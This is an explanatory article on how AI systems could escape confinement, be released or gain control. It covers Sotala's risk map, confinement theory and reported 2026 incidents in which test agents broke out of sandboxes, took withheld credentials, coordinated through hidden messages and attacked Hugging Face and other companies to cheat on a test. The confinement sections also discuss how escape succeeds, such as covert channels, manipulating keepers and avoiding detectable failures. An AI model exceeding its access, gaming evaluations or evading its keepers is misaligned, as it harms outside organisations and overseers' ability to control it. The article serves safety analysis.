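# How an AI could become free to act against people: escape, voluntary release and social manipulation

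## What an AI would need before it could act against people

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish between an AI that would harm people if it could and one that is in a position to do so. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that training may leave a system with goals its makers never intended. If an AI did end up with motives hostile to the people who made or oversee it, what else would have to be true before it harmed anyone?

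An AI would need both freedom to act, meaning that nobody blocks or reverses what it does, and power, meaning that its actions affect things people care about. A bookkeeper with a grudge against the firm can do it no financial harm while a partner checks and countersigns every payment. With sole charge of the petty cash, the bookkeeper might cost the firm a few hundred dollars. The bookkeeper could ruin the firm only if they could also move money out of the main account without a second signature.

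An AI's motive means how it tends to behave. The term doesn't imply that the AI has feelings, and a motive need not involve malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a powerful enough AI could threaten human survival merely by being indifferent to human values, because people and the things they depend on would be raw material for whatever it was pursuing. Hostile action therefore means any deliberate action by an AI against the interests of the people who made or oversee it, whatever its final goal.

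Several groups have since made nearly the same division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives three conditions for a severe loss of control: an AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the categories of means, motive and opportunity. It examines whether AI systems at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of AI systems running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. The companies could redact non-public information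 and could have withdrawn without the public being told, and METR acknowledged that the pilot's design did not provide robust accountability.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantified the idea from criminology. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a score near zero on any one makes the product small. The product correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models failed across 400 simulated cases. Part of that correlation probably comes from the study's design, because a case counted as a failure only if the model both completed the harmful objective and evaded the monitor. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro is more informative. The two had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, and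 Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to monitoring evasion.

These schemes differ over how an AI becomes free. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, an AI gains freedom by getting past a monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes freedom that people largely grant, through access (such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account) and permissions (authority to run code, move money or write to other people). Both happen, and Kaj Sotala's older analysis of the routes by which an AI might become free depends on the distinction between them.

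### Agents, weights, confinement and sandboxes

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so the same model can run in many places at once, under different people's control.

By itself, a model only turns input into output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions with tools over many steps. For example, it might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message, correct the program and email the result. An agent can therefore affect much more than a model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an AI with access to cloud computing infrastructure may have the opportunity to create new computing resources or copy out model weights, while a customer service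 chatbot has no such opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, found that agency was integral to every account of loss of control it identified, and treats autonomy as a necessary condition.

Confinement, also called boxing, means keeping an AI from affecting the world except through channels its keepers allow. For an agent, the usual form is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which it works or undergoes tests. A sandbox might hold some files and a few programs, with a filtered internet connection or none. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so an agent can escape it and act on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's machines. As of September 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had evaded their sandboxes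 and taken unauthorised actions.

### Sotala's map of the routes to freedom

The analysis began as a set of doubts about safety proposals. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They counted confinement and "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, among the more promising ideas for the medium term, but saw two ways in which an oracle might not stay one. Its owners would be tempted to let it act for itself, because that would make it more useful to them. Even if they resisted, people might come to trust its answers so much that they stopped checking them.

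In 2016 Sotala turned these doubts into a list of routes in a series of blog posts titled *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. The series answered critics who said that arguments for AI risk depend on what the opening post called "a series of linear events, each of which has to occur": the AI escapes, then it becomes powerful enough to take over the world, then it does so before anyone notices. If every step is necessary and each is doubtful, the whole chain looks very unlikely. Sotala replied that the risks are disjunctive, meaning that several paths lead to the bad outcome and any one of them could be enough. The opening post dealt with how an AI might gain power, and another post dealt with how it might gain the power to act autonomously. Sotala expanded both in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, published in 2018 in a volume edited by Yampolskiy and dated 2019.

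The full map, as Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summarised it, runs as follows:

- **Escape**
  - by social manipulation, such as deceiving or pressing a keeper
  - by a technical weakness in the confinement
- **Voluntary release**
  - for economic benefit or under competitive pressure
  - for criminal or terrorist reasons
  - for ethical or philosophical reasons
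  - out of confidence in the AI's safety, because it seems too weak to be dangerous or seems to have the right values
  - out of desperation
- **Confined but effectively in control**

The last entry describes an AI that officially only advises. Sotala's example is a corporation whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against its advice. In the bookkeeper's firm, the equivalent is a partner who still countersigns every payment but no longer reads them.

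The list of reasons for releasing an AI grew over time. The survey's discussion of oracles listed competition, desperation and a moral or aesthetic preference for leaving advanced minds free. The 2016 post added confidence in the AI's safety, and the 2018 chapter added criminal and terrorist reasons. Unlike these last two, the earlier reasons could all belong to someone who meant no harm to others.

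Voluntary release includes the case in which people never confined the AI, so "release" is a slightly misleading label. Sotala noted in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards, because they reasonably believed their systems were nowhere near general intelligence, and that many systems were connected directly to the internet. The map lists this case under confidence.

When Sotala announced *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* on the discussion forum LessWrong, a critic repeated the original objection by pointing out that large software projects crash, corrupt their databases and deadlock. The critic called a story in which an AI's first escape attempt meets none of these ordinary failures "highly conjunctive", meaning that too many things have to go right at once. Sotala asked whether the critic was assuming that only one AGI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never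 decide to release it, and that it could not end up effectively in control while still boxed. This reply does not refute the critic's point about any single escape attempt, but it makes the point less important, because a failed attempt rules out only one route for one system.

AI companies now reason about their own models in a similar format. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 assessed eight pathways to harm. One is self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. Another is a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. A third is the sabotage of decisions within major governments, which could happen only if officials had already let the AI into their work. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company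 still used eight pathways then and allowed separately for harm by other routes. Sotala's map needs the same allowance, at least in its finer divisions, because nobody has shown that its five reasons for release are the only ones.

### How much power is enough

What an AI would need depends on the scale of the harm. Discussion long centred on the extreme case. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI dominate the world completely. That level depends on the circumstances. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

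Sotala thought a decisive strategic advantage was too high a bar for judging danger. An AI that destroyed civilisation but perished in the attack would have caused a catastrophe without gaining such an advantage, because Bostrom's definition requires the AI to achieve domination. The 2018 chapter therefore adds a lower bar, the major strategic advantage, which an AI has once its advantages are great enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious harm to people's well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million of them, a figure the 2015 survey also used.

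An AI would need fewer abilities to cause a catastrophe than to dominate the world. Domination would mean overcoming every government and every rival AI, which presumably takes superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in practically every field. A catastrophe would take only what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, abilities that suffice for major damage whatever the AI's weaknesses elsewhere. The chapter focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Human-level intelligence can be enough for an AI in the right position, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

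An AI might also need only temporary freedom to cause a catastrophe, whereas world domination requires lasting freedom. In one of Sotala's scenarios, poorly controlled systems do catastrophic damage before people manage to contain them.

Ten million deaths is a very high threshold, and an AI would need less power to cause lesser harms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, proposed a scale with three degrees: "deviation" for events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. An AI might need only an email account to cause harm of the lowest degree. A claim that some AI "could not act against people" is therefore of little use unless the speaker specifies the degree of harm.

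### In what sense these are prerequisites

Some freedom to act is necessary for hostile action, almost by definition, because an AI whose outputs reach nobody and change nothing cannot hurt anyone. The prerequisites apply to an AI that acts against people on its own account. People could do enormous damage with an AI that meets none of them. A commenter on LessWrong gave an example, which Sotala called an excellent point: a computer with no goals of its own, confined and unable to act, helps a terrorist design a virus. In that case the terrorist supplies both the motive and the freedom to act, and the AI is a tool.

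No particular route is necessary, however, so blocking one leaves the others open. Even if a developer built a box that no AI could get out of, another developer might release an AI to beat the competition, or managers might follow a boxed adviser in everything. Sotala therefore concluded in 2016 that confinement is not enough to rule out disaster, even for someone who knows that the confinement works.

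Nor is any route sufficient. An AI with benign goals might be free for years and harm no one, and a hostile one might get out and find that it had no money, no computers to run on and nobody willing to help. How much power an AI would still lack depends heavily on how it became free. An escaped AI would have to gather resources while its creators hunted for it, whereas an AI whose owners put it in charge of a large corporation would receive freedom and power on the same day. The four example scenarios with which Sotala illustrated the chapter combine the elements in different ways:

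| Scenario | Route to freedom | Main source of power | Advantage | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Escape | Intelligence explosion: an AI improves its own design, again and again | Decisive | One |
| The gradual takeover | Release for economic reasons | People hand over more and more functions | Major | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Escape | Crucial capabilities | Major | Several |
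| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Confined but effectively in control | Crucial capabilities, used through a company that is already powerful | Decisive | One |

Only half of these involve an escape. In the gradual takeover, society comes to depend on AI systems that are profitable and work well, so they gain power before anyone has reason to suspect a hostile motive. Stix and colleagues describe a similar sequence. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems already have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing, which might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction.

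In Sotala's account, social manipulation is both a way for an AI to escape confinement and one of the crucial capabilities that would give it power once free. An AI that was good enough at it might therefore meet two of the prerequisites with a single skill.

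## Confinement and what counts as escape

The idea of confinement comes from computer security, where it first applied to ordinary programs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The program might pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of the leak, whereas a program that did its job badly would produce wrong results that the customer could use as evidence for a complaint. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

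Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this total isolation as "quite impractical", because it would have to rule out even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, which can leak information. The alternative is to list every channel through which information could leak and block each one. Some channels are storage that other programs can read. Others are legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service. Lampson called the rest covert channels, meaning side effects not designed to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine. The list is finite, but Lampson doubted that anyone could complete it rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much could leak through it.

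Lampson's program had an owner waiting outside to collect the data, but an AI might have no accomplice and might work out for itself how to use a channel. Its keepers also want to limit the AI's effects as well as what it reveals. Yampolskiy applied the problem to AI, and Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his definition as restricting an AGI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

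In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means runaway growth in machine intelligence. People would build advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing could leave, and watch it there before deciding whether to let it out. Chalmers concluded that perfect isolation would defeat its own purpose, because an AI must affect people to be useful to them. In a passage quoted by Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wrote that "the moment we observe a virtual environment, some information leaks out".

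*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a looser arrangement, the oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and found that even this presents considerable challenges. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) names the main ones: users could fall into traps, give way to social engineering (manipulation aimed at obtaining access, approval or secrets), or come to depend on the oracle. It still judges oracles "strictly safer than general AIs".

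### The argument that confinement fails

Writers who expect confinement to fail against a much more intelligent system rely on four premises:

1. An AI is useful only if it communicates with people or affects them in some other way.
2. Any channel that serves this purpose is also a possible way out.
3. Keepers much less intelligent than the AI cannot foresee every use of a channel.
4. One failure may be enough to put the AI beyond their reach.

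They conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AI that tried to get out would eventually succeed.

A useful AI must communicate, but perhaps not much. Armstrong suggests an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a thousand answers carry less than 200 bytes, roughly two short sentences. If the oracle could give a probability to three significant figures, each answer would carry about ten bits. Yampolskiy proposed instead limiting the questions to those that people could eventually answer without help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to test first, and the AI would only speed up a discovery the researcher could have made anyway. These restrictions limit how much an AI can say, and they rule out most of what people now buy AI for. But a single "yes" can still redirect a research budget,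 and Armstrong concedes that an oracle could steer people through the content of its answers.

The claim that every channel is a way out has some support from industrial engineering. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes a two-way link between a physical plant and its simulated copy. The link may record the plant accurately and still let a harmful command through. But a channel may be too narrow for an AI to copy itself out. Nobody could move the weights of a large model through a channel that passes 200 bytes per thousand questions. Lampson's idea of limiting a leak when blocking it is impractical therefore works well against copying. It works less well where a person reads the output, because a short message might be enough to get that person to open a wider channel.

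Keepers may not need to foresee every use of a channel if they can limit what any use achieves. Armstrong recommends "dumb" precautions for this reason, because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes this a design principle, recommending safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits, which no amount of intelligence can get around. It builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at the research organisation RAND, who wanted to leave a superintelligent agent only those methods that carry a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. Armstrong likewise thinks a well-designed physical box would stop every kind of escape except social engineering. This approach is therefore much better at securing machines than at securing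 their keepers. In informal role-playing experiments, some people acting as the AI have talked their keepers into letting them out.

A single failure may be enough for an AI to escape, depending partly on what failed. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the warning that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that improves itself, though they may have several at easier versions. But keepers can use several layers of safeguards, so that the failure of one layer is not yet an escape. If each of three independent barriers stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. This calculation holds only if the barriers are independent. If one administrator has authority over all three, an AI that deceives the administrator gets past them all at once.

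A failed attempt may also give the AI away. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An AI that could make a hundred attempts unnoticed would have a 63% chance of getting out. If its keepers notice half of the failures, and stop the AI for good when they do, its chance of ever getting out falls to about 2%, however many attempts it makes. If they notice only one failure in a hundred, the chance is about 50%. Detecting failed attempts can therefore matter as much as making each attempt unlikely to succeed. Lampson notes that a misbehaving program may get caught while trying to escape, but that a successful leak usually leaves no trace.

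These figures make confinement look safer than it is, for two reasons. A capable AI might wait to attempt escape until its chances were good, leaving no earlier attempts to detect. The 2% risk is also for a single system, and with 35 such systems run by different operators, the chance that at least one escapes is about 50%.

The conclusion also applies only to an AI that tries to get out. One that doesn't try might stay in a weak box for years, which is why Huang and colleagues include motive in their score. Armstrong adds that a safe motive should be easier to specify for an oracle than for an AI that acts in the world. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want very different things from an AI that acted for them, but all would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

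Even that modest goal could cause trouble. Sotala and Yampolskiy imagine an oracle that aims to answer accurately but slants some of its answers now so that people will give it more computing power, which would let it answer more accurately later. Besides, people confine an AI largely because they are unsure of its motives. If the objection is right, the AI is less likely to attempt an escape, but an attempt would be just as likely to succeed.

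The argument still shows that nobody can guarantee the confinement of a far more intelligent system that tries to get out, but not that confinement would fail quickly or without anyone noticing. It also weakens as the gap in intelligence narrows. Sotala and Yampolskiy took this middle position. They thought confinement useless against a true superintelligence but valuable as a first line of defence against less advanced systems, and they favoured cheap, ready-made confinement software for projects that reached AGI unexpectedly. They worried, however, that a team taking elementary precautions might believe it had done enough.

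### What isolation costs

Isolation and other restrictions make an AI less useful, so Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that every developer would adopt them. The loss from isolation grows as the AI becomes more capable.

An assistant that arranges business travel has to read web pages, write to hotels and pay them. If its developer blocks any of these, a person must do that part by hand. A programming agent has to run its code to find its mistakes. Customers buy such products for their open channels. The designers of oracles started with a closed box and asked what they could safely let through, whereas the developer of an agent starts with the access the job requires and then forbids particular actions. The product therefore has little confinement from its first day.

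*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI developer that still restricts its internal agents. Some can reach only approved websites and selected tools, and the developer blocks certain higher-risk actions. For its most autonomous uses, it adds a sandbox or an automatic check that can stop an action. It has also set up at least one system in which agents in separate sandboxes share findings and code. This weakens their isolation, but the developer presumably allows it because the agents work better together.

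In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend the security principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task requires. They also expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems harder tasks and wider access. Least privilege offers little protection when the task itself requires broad permissions, as running a company's computer network would.

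### Degrees of escape

An AI that has escaped a sandbox may still be easy to switch off. How serious the escape is depends on where the AI runs afterwards, what it can reach and who controls the machines.

| Degree of escape | What the AI has gained | Who can still switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the internet from a sandbox | Contact with outside computers and people, while the model runs where it did before | The developer, by ending the session |
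| Gaining access to the developer's other systems | Files, accounts or tools that its keepers meant to withhold | The developer, unless the AI has disabled the controls that staff would use |
| Running unsupervised on the developer's computers | Computing power without monitoring or safeguards | The developer, once somebody notices |
| Self-exfiltration | A copy of its weights on outside computers | The developer can stop the original; only whoever controls the outside computers can delete the copy |
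| Running independently elsewhere | The ability to act from machines the developer does not control | Hosting companies, network and power operators, and governments, if they can find every copy |

Switching off an AI does not undo what it has already done. If an agent reaches the internet and sends a hundred emails before an engineer ends the session, the emails stay sent, and any program it has started on another computer keeps running.

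Self-exfiltration and independent running are separate because copied weights do nothing until a person or program runs them. Running them requires suitable computers and a way to pay for or seize them. A developer that discovers the copying quickly might still trace the file before it is run.

The table is ordered by location, from inside the developer's premises to outside, not by danger. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes an AI running without safeguards inside the company's data centre from one running on outside hardware after someone or something has copied out its weights, and suggests that people underrate the internal case. A later post, Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, argues that the internal case can be substantially worse, because the AI might have much more computing power and could interfere with important work,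 presumably including the work of making later models safe. The developer can cut the power, but it first has to realise that a copy is unauthorised, and it may be running a great many authorised copies of the same model.

People can still stop an AI that is running independently, though doing so may harm the public. Gruetzemacher lists what an AI operating at global scale would depend on: data centres, networks, electric power, factories and robots. Authorities could deny it any of these. Their response could range from isolating a few machines in a mild case to shutting down power and production in the most serious, accepting catastrophic public harm to prevent something worse. The AI might still have left dormant copies on scattered devices, so the authorities would have to find and remove them before restoring service.

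People sometimes use "loss of control" for different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in the definition that Gruetzemacher adopts, reserves the term for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox but that an engineer can easily stop does not meet that definition. The same event could qualify under a bill introduced by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Stix and colleagues found no definition accepted across the field, and they worry that loose use of the term will lead to false alarms and then to disbelief.

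### Hard cases

An AI escapes when it gets past its confinement, fully or partly, against its keepers' intention. Some hypothetical cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

Whether an agent has escaped during a security test depends on which boundary the testers meant to hold. Suppose a security team puts an agent in a sandbox and tells it to try to break out, and it does. The agent has shown that it is able to escape, but this doesn't count as an escape because the team wanted it to try. If the sandbox is inside a closed laboratory network and the agent breaks out of that too, it has escaped, because nobody intended it to leave the network, even though it was arguably still following its instructions.

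A company gives an agent internet access so that it can compare suppliers' prices, and the agent posts false reviews of a competitor. The agent has misused access it already had, and a better sandbox would not have prevented the harm. If the agent had instead used the connection to enter the company's payroll system, which the company had closed to it, it would have escaped by extending its own reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists this kind of unauthorised acquisition as a warning sign, along with gaining higher permissions and recruiting human helpers.

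If thieves break into a developer's offices and copy a model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy as completely as it would after a self-exfiltration, but this is theft because the AI has done nothing. If the thieves, who now possess the model, then let it act freely, they have released it voluntarily. If the AI had instead tricked an employee into carrying the weights out, it would have escaped by social manipulation. An employee who carried them out from personal conviction, with no prompting from the AI, would be releasing it voluntarily. Investigators might find it hard to tell these cases apart at first, but in each case they would start by looking for the computers that hold the copy.

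An AI agent can also escape through a connection that an engineer left open by mistake, even if it only fetches a file that it needs for its assigned task. This counts as an escape because the keepers meant the connection to be closed, although the agent broke no barrier and may have had no information that the connection was off limits. An escape therefore proves that confinement failed, but further evidence is needed to show that the AI had a hostile motive. The developer described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recognises that a system as capable as its own model could get out of a wrongly configured sandbox.

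## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published accounts of their own AI agents getting past the limits of a test. Most of the tests measured hacking ability. To learn how much damage a new model could do in the wrong hands, a company switches off safeguards that would block hacking in a released product, then asks the model to break into a computer. With those safeguards off, the sandbox may be the only barrier between the model and other people's computers.

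### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape a secured sandbox computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few chosen services.

The model gained broad access to the internet and sent the message. Without being asked, it also posted details of its escape method on several websites that were public but hard to find. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The system card mentions no damage to anyone else's computers.

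This was at most the lowest degree of escape, since the model reached the internet but kept running on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic notes that those machines were separate from the sandbox, and that the model showed no ability to reach its own weights or any internal system. It may not count as an escape, because an escape goes against the keepers' intention and this model had been told to get out and contact somebody outside. Only the publication was clearly unwanted, and the model did that by misusing access it already had.

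Some lesser-known incidents in the same document fit the definition better. Several times, early versions of the model obtained credentials (passwords and access keys) that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, though nobody had asked them to. This is the second degree of escape, access to the developer's other systems. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It conceded that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let its staff use them.

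Outside testers found an early version of the model highly capable of escaping sandboxes that had known flaws or wrong settings, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Anthropic treats that result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on its output.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

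The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was told to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

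OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. None had a direct connection to the internet, although they could install software through an internal service.

On 8 July agents reached the public internet and found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Users had left the credentials exposed online. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its customers.

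About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% took part. Many runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that, by Hugging Face's count, the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

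Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised them as credentials it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI.

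OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that date an internal team saw one agent both leaving notes and using the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July agent activity caused an outage of the service that supplied software. Staff then discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

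Noticing a failed or partial escape protects people only if the AI's operators then stop it permanently. OpenAI's staff noticed such an escape twice in the weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. In an update, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. It reported no effect on its customers' data, but by 19 July agents had administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys. That activity played no part in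 the attack on Hugging Face.

This incident was much more extensive than the one with Mythos Preview. The agents reached the internet, then other organisations' systems and parts of OpenAI's own. They ran programs on outside computers, but the models stayed on OpenAI's machines, so the company could stop the activity by ending the runs. OpenAI's list of key events includes no copying of weights. The company began ending the runs about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model.

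That places the incident at the second degree of escape. It arguably reached the third, an AI running unsupervised on its developer's computers, because for eleven days OpenAI did not know what many of the agents were doing with the computing power, although it had started every run itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an incident as a loss of control only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and in this case it was neither.

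### Why the agents attacked, and how firmly anyone knows

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. The three concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to help themselves cheat on the test.

The trouble started when agents could not solve tasks honestly and looked for another way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of the targets impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and OpenAI found that this group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the exchange.

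Within hours the agents had a general method for producing the flags. They held back from using it because they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records showing how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

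On 21 July, OpenAI gave a slightly different account, saying that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents wanted solutions, but that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive, because many agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution. In both accounts, the agents wanted a better score. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

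The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and agreed the inquiry's scope with OpenAI in advance. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

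They needed that access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, and they sometimes took a long time to catch them. It once missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another time it invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

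After tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, the investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of that activity. The account of the agents' aims is less certain than these figures because it depends on passages of reasoning that an AI selected and summarised. However, OpenAI's separate finding about unsolved tasks supports it, because a wish to cheat would be strongest where honest success was impossible.

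### Anthropic's four incidents

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, and a fourth became known in August.

In each test, Claude had to find a flag on another machine in a fictional setting built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. The prompt set no limit on where Claude could look for the flag, presumably because the setting was supposed to be sealed. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open without either company knowing.

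| Model | What it did | Reported harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Credentials taken, several hundred rows of data exposed, records deleted | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
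| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public library | 15 real systems ran it; the model entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified the first three incidents. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had harmed an outside organisation or entered its systems. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

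The review missed the earliest case, a January incident with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which an automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

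These cases suggest that there have been more incidents than the public record shows. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had reported one, and its first search still missed one. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outside investigators examine the worst ones.

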